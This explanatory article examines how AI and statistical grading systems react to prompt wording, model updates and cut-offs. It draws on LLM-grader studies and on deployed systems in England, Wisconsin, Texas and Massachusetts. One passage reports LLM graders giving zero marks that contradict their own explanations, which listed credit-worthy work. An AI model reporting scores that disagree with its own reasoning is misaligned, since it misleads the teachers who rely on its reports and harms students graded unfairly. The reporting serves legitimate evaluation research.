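In September 2026, Habibullah and colleagues published a test of this kind on two practical exams from one university. In the first, 570 students took a computer-vision exam worth 35 marks, excluding bonus questions. In the second, 1,038 students took an introductory machine-learning exam worth about 65 marks. The students wrote code, and two human graders independently marked each submission. On the first exam, the graders' average difference was the 2.61 marks mentioned earlier, ranging from 0.85 to 3.55 across pairs of graders. On the second, it was 5.13 marks.

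The researchers compared each model's marks with the average of the two human graders' marks. Their ordinary prompt contained the rubric, a model solution and the sentence "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." With this prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a mean absolute error of 1.64 marks on the first exam. The 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had errors between 2.85 and 7.49 marks. An average is easier to match than one person's mark because the two graders' errors partly cancel, but Gemini also differed from the individual graders by about 2.08 marks, less than the graders differed from each other.

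The researchers then replaced the sentence about being strict but fair with a harsher preamble and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The new preamble opened with "You are a HARSH teaching assistant." It then required the lowest defensible score for work that was incomplete, faulty or inconsistent with the rubric, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The table shows the MAE of some of the models under both prompts.

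| Model | First exam, ordinary | First exam, strict | Second exam, ordinary | Second exam, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (open) | 3.14 | 3.78 | 10.10 | 6.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | 3.14 | 9.82 | 10.64 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open) | 4.52 | 13.52 | 4.70 | 10.17 |
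| Mistral-Small-24B (open) | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |

The preamble raised the error of 14 of the 17 open models to 8 marks or more on the first exam. The 8-mark threshold is a convention, set at about three times the human disagreement, and one of the three models below it had an error of 7.92. But many of the failures were far above the threshold. One model gave all 570 students zero, another gave almost all of them zero, and a third gave an average of 0.56 marks. Larger models did not reliably do better. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), had an error of 21.02.

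### Which sentences did the damage

Habibullah and colleagues separated the preamble's tone from its grading policy by keeping the two policy sentences and changing only the adjective. Mistral-Small-24B still had an error of 25.05 when the preamble called it a "FAIR" teaching assistant. In another test, they kept the "HARSH" opening and added the policy sentences individually and together.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | "HARSH" opening only | With lowest-score sentence | With no-partial-credit sentence | With both |
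|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The opening alone raised the error by less than 2 marks. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the models give zero to all or nearly all students. The ban contradicts the rubric, which divides each question into small tasks with their own marks. It also depends on whether the code runs, which the models could not check because the software removed all program output from the submissions and nothing executed the code.

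The open models failed in different ways. Five usually gave zero for all of a student's work if they gave any zeros. Five others often gave zero for one question while marking the rest, and seven lowered marks without giving many zeros. The last pattern is the easiest to correct because a school could add marks back, whereas a row of zeros contains no information about who did well.

In some cases the mark a model gave contradicted its explanation. The researchers read the explanations from two models that had given many zeros on the first question. In 20% of one model's zeros and 43% of the other's, the explanation listed tasks that deserved credit. In one case both human graders had given 12 out of 12, and the marks in the model's explanation added up to 10, but the model gave a score of 0.

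The cause of this is still unclear. One possibility is a conflict between the preamble and the rubric, but then removing the detailed breakdown of marks from the prompt should have reduced the error. Removing it increased the error in all five models tested on the first exam. On the second, it increased the error in two models and hardly changed it in the other three.

### Obedience or malfunction

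The strict preamble changed the meaning of the instructions as well as their wording, so the lower marks came partly from following them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) separates trivial edits to a prompt, such as a typing error, an extra line break or a synonym, from reworked instructions. It treats a reworked prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. By that standard, the preamble created a new instrument, and the figure of 14 out of 17 doesn't show how often a harmless rewording would ruin a grader.

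The human graders had used the normal rubric, which allows partial credit. Nobody marked the exams under the strict policy, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of each model's error came from following that policy. But following it cannot explain a zero for work that two people had given full marks, or a zero for every student in a class that averaged about 26 out of 35.

Two milder preambles, which asked for rigour or exactness without the policy sentences, are closer to a simple rewording. Each pushed only 2 of 13 open models over the threshold, but the one asking for exactness roughly doubled GLM-4.5-Air's error, from 5.66 to 11.29 marks.

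### Closed models and the second exam

Closed models, which users can reach only through the supplier, did not collapse under the strict preamble, but they did grade more harshly. On the first exam, GPT-5.5's marks went from 1.65 below the human average to 4.25 below. If every student lost those 2.6 marks and each grade covered 5 marks, about half the class would drop a grade. A model can therefore keep students in roughly the right order and still change a large share of their grades.

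On the second exam, the preamble raised the error of ten open models and lowered it for seven. With the ordinary prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked this exam too generously, so the extra harshness offset some of that generosity. Qwen2.5-72B went from 10.31 marks above the human average to 1.67 below it, and its error halved. On the first exam, where its marks had been almost unbiased, the preamble tripled its error. Testing only on the second exam would therefore have made the preamble look like an improvement for this model.

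An instruction to be lenient could increase the error by as much. It raised the error of Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheaper closed model, from 7.53 to 17.86 marks on the second exam.

### Repair by prompting and by training

The simplest repair is to delete the two policy sentences. Habibullah and colleagues also tried to repair the grading of four of the damaged models while keeping the preamble. Asking for a separate decision on each small task in the rubric restored usable marks in only one model. Having the model grade once with each prompt and then settle the differences in a third call brought the marks roughly back to what the ordinary prompt gave alone, at three times the cost.

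Training worked much better. The researchers trained five open models on about 3,900 answers from both exams using LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The target was the average of the two human marks, and the models were tested on other students from the same exams. The table gives the errors for the 114 test students on the first exam, whose human graders differed by 2.83 marks.

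| Model | Before training, ordinary | Before training, strict | After training, ordinary | After training, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.60 | 12.00 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.06 | 23.81 | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.76 | 17.28 | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.29 | 10.10 | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.99 | 25.28 | 2.01 | 1.96 |

The trained models did as well on the second exam, with errors of 3.29 to 3.53 marks, while the human graders differed by 5.19. None of the harsh preambles raised a trained model's error by more than 0.32 marks on either exam. The lenient preamble still raised one model's error on the second exam from 3.45 to 5.26 marks.

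Training models only on the first exam also reduced their average error on the second, from 7.95 to 5.36. Both exams came from the same university, so it is unknown whether the benefit would carry over to another institution's rubric and students.

The trained models are overstable with respect to their instructions. If a teacher decided to stop giving partial credit, the models would go on marking almost as before. This stability is useful when a prompt contains a careless sentence, but a school that changed its grading policy would probably have to retrain its model.

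### Ordinary choices in a prompt

Teachers who mark with AI must decide whether to include the full rubric and how to ask for the mark. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested such choices on psychology assignments from three British universities. They wrote 27 prompts that varied the amount of rubric, the information about the usual spread of marks, and the procedure, such as marking each criterion separately. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked about 150 assignments with every prompt.

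The researchers measured accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE), which resembles the MAE but gives more weight to large errors. Gemini's RMSE ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points out of 100 depending on the prompt, a difference of about a third of a British degree class. Claude's varied by 1.2 points and GPT's by 0.7. No prompt was best for all three models. Including the university's full rubric didn't help any of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Telling the models not to bunch marks in the middle of the scale didn't help either, and made Claude less accurate.

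The best prompt also differed between universities. Some of that may be chance, because one university contributed only 27 complete assignments to this comparison. These average errors again don't show how many students would have changed degree class with a different prompt.

### Earlier grading in the same conversation

In a chat, the software sends the previous conversation to the LLM with each new message, because the LLM itself stores no earlier requests. If a teacher pastes one report after another into the same chat, the model's input for the last report contains all the earlier reports and their grades.

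In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reports from a graduate software engineering course. The model graded each report separately, then all of them in one continuous conversation, once in alphabetical order of file name and once in reverse. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

The grades from both continuous conversations differed significantly from the separate ones, and the students' ranking changed too. On a scale where 1 means full consistency, the separate grades had a consistency of 0.37 with the alphabetical conversation and 0.51 with the reverse one. The two conversations had a consistency of 0.53 with each other, so a student's rank depended partly on where her file name fell in the alphabet. When Grok graded a larger set of 180 reports separately several times, the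 consistency between single runs was at least 0.67. Averages of three runs should be more consistent than single runs, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that grading earlier reports in the same conversation moves the model's standards away from those of human graders, but their evidence is weak. They checked how many of the reports with low human grades were in the bottom fifth of Grok's ranking. Their percentages correspond to 5 out of 12 reports with separate grading, and 4 and 3 out of 12 with the two conversations. A difference of one or two reports could easily be due to chance. The study also doesn't report how many letter grades changed or whether grading became harsher or milder. Starting a new session for each report takes little effort, so a school could do this without waiting for better evidence.

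### Twelve graders with different standards

A new model may interpret essays as well as the old one and still mark more harshly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this difference, called severity, across 12 LLMs from four providers. The models scored 2,377 essays, of which 1,400 were in English and 977 in Portuguese. The Portuguese essays were written as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and marked from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay at least three times, except that one model became unavailable before the English essays were scored.

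On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below, a difference of 219 points between the two models. The correlation with the human marks was similar for all 12 models, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, so a constant difference between them doesn't affect it. A school that chose a model by its correlation alone would not know how many students the model would fail.

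The human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and little is known about the markers, so it is uncertain how harsh each model was by an official standard. This doesn't affect the 219-point span, since all the models scored the same essays. The English essays had marks from two trained people, whose averages differed by no more than about 1% of the scale, while the most and least severe models were 15% to 33% apart. Sunkavalli found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the two people, even after allowing for the wider spread expected from eleven markers than from two.

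The study also tested a paraphrase of the rubric that was meant to keep its meaning. The 11 models form 55 pairs, and the paraphrase reversed which model was more severe in about 3 pairs for Portuguese essays and about 12 for a set of English essays. This is cleaner evidence of sensitivity to wording than the strict preamble, although it concerns the models' average severity rather than individual grades.

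### When the supplier changes the model

Five of the comparisons were between an older and a newer model from the same provider. A positive number in the table means the newer model was more generous.

| Older version | Newer version | Change in average score out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
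| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could plausibly produce, and they had no common direction. Claude Sonnet graded more generously after one update and much more harshly after the next, so a school can't predict the effect of an update from the previous one. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' writing would seem to have worsened by 133 points.

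Sunkavalli ran all the models on one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, so the differences could come from the models or from how the platform runs them. Other platforms might produce different shifts. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting data, but no outside body confirmed the date. Sunkavalli has released the scores and code.

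Two of the predictions failed. Sunkavalli had expected updates to change severity without changing a common measure of agreement with human marks, so that schools would not notice, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. The other prediction was that correcting for severity would change which models looked best. The few changes in rank were smaller than chance alone could produce, though the test could only have detected fairly large ones.

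To detect a change of version, a school can have both versions score the same essays and compare the results. In simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Claude Opus took about 100 essays. A school should store the old scores, because it may lose access to the old model. During the study, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's.

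### Pass marks before and after calibration

Nova Lite marked the Portuguese essays 148 points too low on average. When Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays failed on the model's marks but passed on the human ones, and 1% did the reverse. Sunkavalli then calibrated the scores by calculating the model's average error on 100 essays with human marks and adding the difference to its other scores. This cut the share of wrongly failed essays to 10% but raised the share of wrongly passed ones to 16%, so 26% of the results were still wrong.

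Some of those errors may come from mistakes in the human marks. But when two trained markers graded a set of English essays, one wrongly failed only 4% of them, judged by the other's marks. The uncalibrated models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%.

Calibrating on even 10 marked essays reduced the average RMSE of the 12 models from 191 points to 167, and calibrating on 100 reduced it to 160. More essays can't remove the rest of the error, because calibration adds the same number to every score and a model's errors vary from essay to essay. Calibrating each version separately also removed the false 133-point decline, leaving an error of about 13 points or less in 95% of simulated cases. The calibration tests were not part of the original plan.

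A constant correction works less well if a model is too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones. This pattern appeared in two of the four English sets, but was absent in one and reversed in another. Corsi and colleagues also found that their models bunched marks towards the middle, so they tried stretching the scale back out. This restored the spread of marks but increased the errors, and the average error of the combined models was 1.15 points higher than with a constant correction.

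### Repeated runs

Averaging several runs of the same model removes only one part of its error. The table shows the typical size of different kinds of variation in the Portuguese scores, calculated from Sunkavalli's estimates.

| Source of variation | Typical size in points |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 117 |
| Differences in severity between models | 64 |
| A model's particular view of an essay | 59 |
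| Differences between runs of the same model | 43 |

If a school averages the scores from k runs, the standard deviation due to random variation falls to 43 / √k, or about 25 points for three runs. Averaging does not change the model's overall severity or how it tends to score a particular essay. Suppose Rita's essay deserves 620 and the pass mark is 600, but the model's scores for it average 520 over many runs. She has about a 3% chance of passing on a single run and less than a 0.1% chance on the average of three, so averaging makes her more likely to fail wrongly.

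This fits the measured accuracy. Each model's scores were reasonably repeatable after one or two runs. But even after averaging, the best model for each of the four English sets had a smaller error than a second trained marker on only one set.

A school can also reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A temperature of 0 amounts to the greedy decoding described earlier. In Sunkavalli's study, a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs. Lowering it to 0 changed average severity by at most 9 points.

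Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical marks. In five runs at this setting, Gemini Flash-Lite repeated every mark on the first exam used by Habibullah and colleagues but only 59% on the second. Corsi and colleagues had models grade 165 assignments five times each at temperature 0. Depending on the model, about 1 to 22 of the assignments did not get the same degree class every time.

Averaging the marks from different models cancels errors only if the models' errors differ. All three of Corsi's models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. At each university, the averaged marks were no more accurate than those of the best single model. They were usually nearly as accurate, though, which is useful to a school that doesn't know which model will suit its students best.

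## What deployed grading and warning systems have shown

Exam authorities and school systems have used automated grading and warning systems on hundreds of thousands of students. Public accounts of these systems rarely report how many predictions change when one input is altered, which researchers measure in experiments. But some accounts give the cut-offs and the number of students near them. In Wisconsin, researchers also compared outcomes for students on either side of the cut-off.

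### England's calculated grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Students still needed grades for their GCSEs, normally taken at 16, and A levels, normally taken at 18. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, designed a procedure for calculating them and described it in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Ofqual chose the formulas itself rather than training a model to predict grades, and the exam boards filled in the numbers from past results.

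Teachers first stated the grade that each student would most likely have got in each subject. They also ranked the students from strongest to weakest. For larger groups of students, the exam boards used the ranking but not the stated grades, and followed these steps:

1. They worked out what share of the school's students had reached each grade or better in the subject in recent years.
2. From national data on students with similar earlier results, they calculated what shares they would have expected for those past students and for the 2020 students.
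3. They adjusted the school's past shares by the difference between the two expectations.
4. They gave out provisional grades down the ranking, matching the adjusted shares as closely as possible.
5. They converted each student's place into a mark and set national cut-offs on that mark, so that results across the country came close to a national prediction for the subject.

The formula for the third step was

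predicted share = past share + r × (expected share in 2020 − expected share in the past)

where r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were available, either in the past or in 2020, whichever was lower. Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 students in a subject. In the past, 42.7% of its students had got a B or better. The expected shares were 43.7% for 2020 and 38.3% for the past, and r was 0.89, so the predicted share was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%. That is 16.6 students, which the boards would round to 17.

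| Grade | Predicted share with this grade or better | Students with this grade or better | Places in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.9% | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| A | 22.7% | 8 | 4 to 8 |
| B | 47.5% | 17 | 9 to 17 |
| C | 79.1% | 28 | 18 to 28 |
| D | 92.3% | 32 | 29 to 32 |
| E | 96.9% | 34 | 33 and 34 |
| Ungraded | 100% | 35 | 35 |

### What one place in the ranking could change

In this example, the 17th student provisionally gets a B and the 18th a C. If their teacher had ranked them the other way round, they would have swapped grades. The 35 ranked students form 34 pairs of neighbours, and in 6 of these pairs (18%) a swap would change both students' grades. Twelve students are right next to a cut-off.

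A student's grade also depended on the results of past students at her school. The school in the example had 89 past students, of whom 38 got a B or better. If one of those 38 had got a C instead, the predicted share would have been 46.4%, enough for only 16 students, and the 17th student in 2020 would provisionally have got a C. By Ofqual's formula, her mark is only about 1.5 above the provisional cut-off for a B, on a scale with 100 marks per grade. She would therefore also have dropped to a C if the exam boards had raised the national cut-off by 2 marks in the last step.

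The 18th student's own work affected her calculated grade only through her place in the ranking. If she had learned more during the year but still ranked 18th, her grade would have stayed the same. The procedure was therefore overstable with respect to her achievement, even though moving one place in the ranking could change her grade.

Ofqual relaxed the ranking requirement where teachers could not realistically rank students precisely. In schools and colleges with more than 500 students entered for GCSE English language or mathematics, the exam boards put students with expected grades from 1 to 4 into groups of ten. Everyone in a group received the highest grade that the procedure gave to any of its members. A student's place within the group no longer mattered, but the tenth and eleventh students, who were in different groups, could still get different grades.

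### Different treatment for small groups

A handful of past results is weak evidence about this year's students, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for the smallest groups. It measured the size of a group by the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the number in the past data:

size = 2 / (1 / students in 2020 + 1 / past students)

Students received their teachers' grades when the size was below 5. The exam boards used only the statistical prediction when it was above 15. Between 5 and 15, they combined the two, and the weight on the teachers' grades fell linearly from 100% to 0%. A school with 8 students in 2020 and 24 in the past had a size of 12, so its teachers' grades counted for 30%. With a ninth student in 2020, they would have counted for 19%.

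Ofqual considered a different formula, based on the statistical error of the predictions, but it would have needed a sudden switch to the pure prediction at some size. Ofqual rejected this because schools just above and just below that size would have been treated very differently. The gradual change it used instead avoided a jump in the predicted shares.

Group size made a large difference because teachers' grades were generous. Teachers would have given an A or better to 37.7% of A-level entries, compared with the 25.2% that received one in 2019. About 70% of the schools and colleges entering students for A-level German had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 9% for mathematics. The share of calculated grades at A or better rose by 13.3 percentage points in German and by 0.8 in mathematics.

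The share also rose by 4.7 points in independent schools but by only 0.3 in sixth-form and further education colleges. Smaller classes may explain part of that gap. Ofqual's figures don't separate class size from other causes, and Ofqual noted that changes also differ between types of school in a normal year.

### How many grades changed, and what carries over

The procedure put 39% of 718,276 A-level grades below the teacher's grade and 2% above it. These are differences between two grading methods, so they don't count as flips. Ofqual checked the procedure's accuracy on 2019 results but assumed that schools' rankings were correct, so the check can't measure how many wrong grades resulted from teachers being unable to tell apart two students ranked next to each other.

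A notice on the *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) refers to a decision on 17 August 2020 to award teachers' grades. The *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that each student finally received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. A low place in the ranking could therefore no longer pull a grade below the teacher's, though a high place still helped the few students whose calculated grade was better.

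If a school used a trained model to rank its students and then gave a fixed share of them each grade, it would have the same problem with neighbours in the ranking. Its results would also depend on past students, as they did in England. But the England case is not evidence about sudden drops inside a decision tree or neural network, because no trained model produced the marks.

### Wisconsin's dropout labels

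The US state of Wisconsin used trained models to warn schools about students at risk of dropping out. Its Department of Public Instruction ran the system from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year the department trained new models, including random forests and boosted trees, on more than 40 facts about each student and school, such as attendance and test scores. The models estimated the probability that a student would finish high school on time. Schools also saw a label coloured green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

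Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, describe how the department turned scores into labels. It set a single threshold at 0.785 and allowed for an error of about 0.03 in either direction, which in effect created two cut-offs. Students with scores below about 0.755 got a red label, those above about 0.815 got a green one, and those in between got a yellow one.

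The department chose the threshold to get a suitable number of students in each category, not because risk suddenly rose at that point. The models also underestimated how many students would graduate, but their scores still ranked students usefully. Nearly 97% of students labeled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled yellow and fewer than 70% of those labeled red.

### Students just on either side of a label

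Perdomo and colleagues used the two cut-offs to test whether the labels helped students. Students just above and just below a cut-off are very similar, so their labels differ largely by chance. If a red label brings extra help and the help works, the graduation rate should be higher just below the red cut-off than just above it. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

The researchers studied students whose scores were within 0.01 of a cut-off, in districts that logged into the system at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to the graduation results on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the lines there. They then repeated the analysis with narrower and wider score bands. A positive number in the table means the higher-risk label was associated with a higher graduation rate.

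| Change of label | Distance from the cut-off | Students | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow to red | Up to 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Yellow to red | Up to 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Yellow to red | Up to 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Green to yellow | Up to 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

A red label may have raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points. That would be a large benefit from a tiny difference in score, but every interval included zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The estimate for the red label halved when the researchers doubled the width of the band. For girls, non-White students and students entitled to free or cheaper school lunches, the estimates were smaller than 4.8 points, and their intervals also included zero.

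Even a clear finding of no effect would have been hard to interpret, because the department gave schools no detailed instructions on how to respond to a label and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. The schools may have offered help that didn't work, or they may have treated students with yellow and red labels alike. The comparison also applies only to students near a cut-off, not to those with very low scores.

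About 4,600 students scored within 0.01 of one of the two cut-offs, close enough that a small change in score could change their labels. They made up about 2% of the roughly 215,000 students in the four year groups studied, and a somewhat larger share of those in districts that used the system. A shift of 0.01 in one direction would change only some of these labels. The study doesn't report how much one more absence changed a student's score, so the number of labels an absence would have changed can't be calculated from it. Retraining could also move a student across a cut-off, because the models varied from year to year.

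### A warning that ignores the individual student

Perdomo and colleagues also trained a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Of the 11% of students this model scored lowest, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used facts about individual students. The researchers argue that both groups clearly need support, so directing help by school would raise graduation rates about as much as directing it by individual student. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-based approach would also be easier to act on.

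Errors in a student's own record can't affect a school-based model, but its prediction also won't change if a student in a successful school starts missing classes. Perdomo and colleagues found that the school-based model left about 10% of students in their test data out of the high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. If a school's score is near the cut-off, a slight change in the school's average could also move every student who shares that score into a different category.

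### Essay scores in Texas

Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated grader for written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR. The state built the grader from 3,000 human-scored answers (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary human scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before.

According to the Texas Education Agency, the automated grader scores each answer first, and human scorers then receive at least a quarter of the answers, including some for which the grader's confidence is low. The agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the grader did poorly on these low-confidence answers, which the agency took as a sign that the grader was sending the right answers to people. That is a reasonable conclusion, but under any such rule, a slight change in an answer near the confidence limit could determine whether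 a person reads it.

School leaders soon questioned the results. The superintendent in Dallas told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students, depending on their year, had scored zero on written answers. ESC Region 13, a regional education service centre, replied in *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* that the zeros were correct, because students had written about something else or hadn't answered the question. The number of zeros can't settle the dispute, because scores might have fallen even with human markers. Slides from the Texas Education Agency show that the state also changed its essay questions and scoring rubrics when it redesigned the test.

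In one school year, students took more than 3 million reading tests, and the state was asked to rescore about 21,600 of them. Nearly 6,200 of those scores had changed when the Longview News-Journal published *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, and the state was still working through the requests. This is 28% of the tests under review but only about 0.2% of all the tests.

Neither percentage is the automated grader's error rate. People probably asked for reviews of scores that looked too low, and human scorers may have produced some of the original scores. The agency also never lowers a score on review, so the figures leave out any answers that the second marker thought had scored too high. Both markers saw the same answer, so a changed score shows that they disagreed, but not that the first marker was sensitive to small changes in wording.

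In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that an annual review had raised scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, or roughly 27,000 exams. The agency said the automated grader had scored none of the answers in question, so the changes were not evidence that it had failed. The answers were short entries, such as a number, a word or a phrase, and subject experts had rescored them.

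The case still illustrates how cut-offs affect school ratings. Texas rates each school from A to F, based partly on test results, and the review raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that one Galveston school that had received a D gained six points and reached 75. Most of the higher exam scores cannot have changed a rating, since so few ratings rose.

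### A software fault in Massachusetts

In 2025, Massachusetts found errors in the automated scores for its state test essays. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays were affected, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a summary of a Boston.com news report. The errors affected one or two students in each of 145 districts. After a teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in July, the testing contractor rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others.

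One essay's score rose from 0 to 6 points out of 7. The state's essays for the third to fifth year of school earn up to 4 points for ideas and 3 for language, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*.

According to the summary, the cause was a temporary technical issue. This was a software fault, and nothing in the account suggests that the students' wording triggered it. The teacher could spot it because a zero on a good essay looks wrong. The teacher would probably not notice if an essay lost one point because of a synonym, since there would be no second version to compare it with.

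## How to test a grading model for sensitivity

A tester can create a second version of an essay or record, which the Massachusetts teacher didn't have, then run both versions through the model and compare the results. The five steps below do this for a model that predicts grades from student records, using Rita's record as the example. Models that grade written work need some different checks, which come last.

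### Deciding what should happen

Before running a test, the tester should write down how each change to the input should affect the grade. The test should include some changes that deserve a different grade. Without them, a model that passed every student would get a perfect result, because its grades would never change.

| Change | Expected result | Fault if this doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rita's mother works in health care instead of being at home | Same score | The model uses a fact that the school considers irrelevant. |
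| Rita has 8 absences instead of 7 | Same score or slightly lower | Oversensitive |
| Rita's second mark is 4 instead of 10 | Much lower score and a fail | Overstable |
| Rita writes "big" instead of "large" in a science answer | Same score | Oversensitive |
| Rita adds "not" to a correct key sentence | Lower score | Overstable |

### Step 1: Match the changes to real errors

A test is most informative if its changes are about as large as the errors that really occur. The medical study *Everything is Varied* (Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues, 2022) used this design to test seven types of model that diagnose COVID-19 from routine blood tests. A person's blood values vary from day to day, and laboratory instruments add some variation. The researchers took the size of this variation from studies that had measured the same people repeatedly. For each of 1,422 patients, they generated slightly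 different blood values and compared the models' results on the original and altered values.

The best accuracy fell from 80% on the original values to 50% on the altered ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. Even the least affected model lost 25 percentage points, so on average at least a quarter of its diagnoses must have changed. The best ROC-AUC, the ranking measure described earlier, fell from 0.87 to 0.69, and the smallest loss was 0.12.

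For four of the most informative blood values, a statistical test showed no significant difference between the distributions in the original and altered data. A school that only checked whether this year's records resembled last year's could therefore miss a similar problem.

Campagner and colleagues simplified by assuming that the variation followed a bell curve and that each blood value varied independently of the others. When they trained models on 100 altered copies of each patient's record, the best accuracy on altered values was 79%, so most of the loss was avoidable in this simulation. But the size of the simulated variation depended on whether the patient had COVID-19, which may have given these models an extra clue. The losses also can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in schools, where the data and the errors are different.

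A school can copy the design by measuring its own errors. For the second mark, it could give some pupils two equivalent tests and have two teachers mark each one. The medical researchers separate the two sources of variation with a formula that also works here:

variation in a pupil's performance = √(total variation² − marking variation²)

If the same pupil's marks typically vary by 1.0 and two teachers' marks for the same test by 0.6, the pupil's own performance varies by √(1.00 − 0.36) = 0.8 marks. For absences, the school could compare its database with the class registers. If 20 of 500 records are wrong, nearly all by one absence, the tester should add or subtract one absence, and such errors affect about 4% of records.

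A school without such measurements could follow a method from the model-risk department of the bank Wells Fargo. In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) set the size of the noise they add as a percentage of each column's standard deviation, or typical spread. They then round columns that hold whole numbers, such as absences. Rounding can make the test too easy by removing the noise. If absences have a standard deviation of 8 and the noise is 2% of that, fewer than 2 in 1,000 draws will change the number of absences. The researchers therefore used more noise for whole-number columns.

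They also let related columns change together, so that the altered data keep the same correlations as the original. This makes sense for a pupil who has a bad month and does worse in several subjects, but not for typing errors, because a clerk who enters the wrong number of absences doesn't also change the pupil's marks.

### Step 2: Vary one input at a time

The tester now keeps the rest of Rita's record fixed, runs the model for every number of absences from 0 to 93 and plots the score, with a line at the pass mark. For the one-split decision tree described earlier, the plot would show the score dropping at the eighth absence and staying flat afterwards. A plot can also reveal a glitch, where the score falls and then recovers within a few absences.

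A separate plot should show how the predicted grade changes with the second mark. The line should rise clearly from left to right. A flat line would be a more serious fault than a small jump, because it would mean the prediction doesn't depend on the most informative input.

The tester should repeat the plots for pupils with different marks, including some near each cut-off, because one pupil's plots can miss a jump. For example, with the Cortez and Silva tree that splits at 7 absences, Rita's plot would show no jump there, because her first mark is too low for that split to apply. Smooth plots for all these pupils still don't rule out a jump that occurs only when two entries change together.

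### Checking for steps at round numbers

A sudden drop in the predicted grade at exactly 10 or 20 absences is worth checking, because the effect of missed lessons on learning is unlikely to begin at a round number. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues developed tests for such steps on hospital data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025). They fitted a model that estimates a patient's risk of death by adding up separate curves for age, blood values and other factors. Each curve can have steps, and they can examine it on its own.

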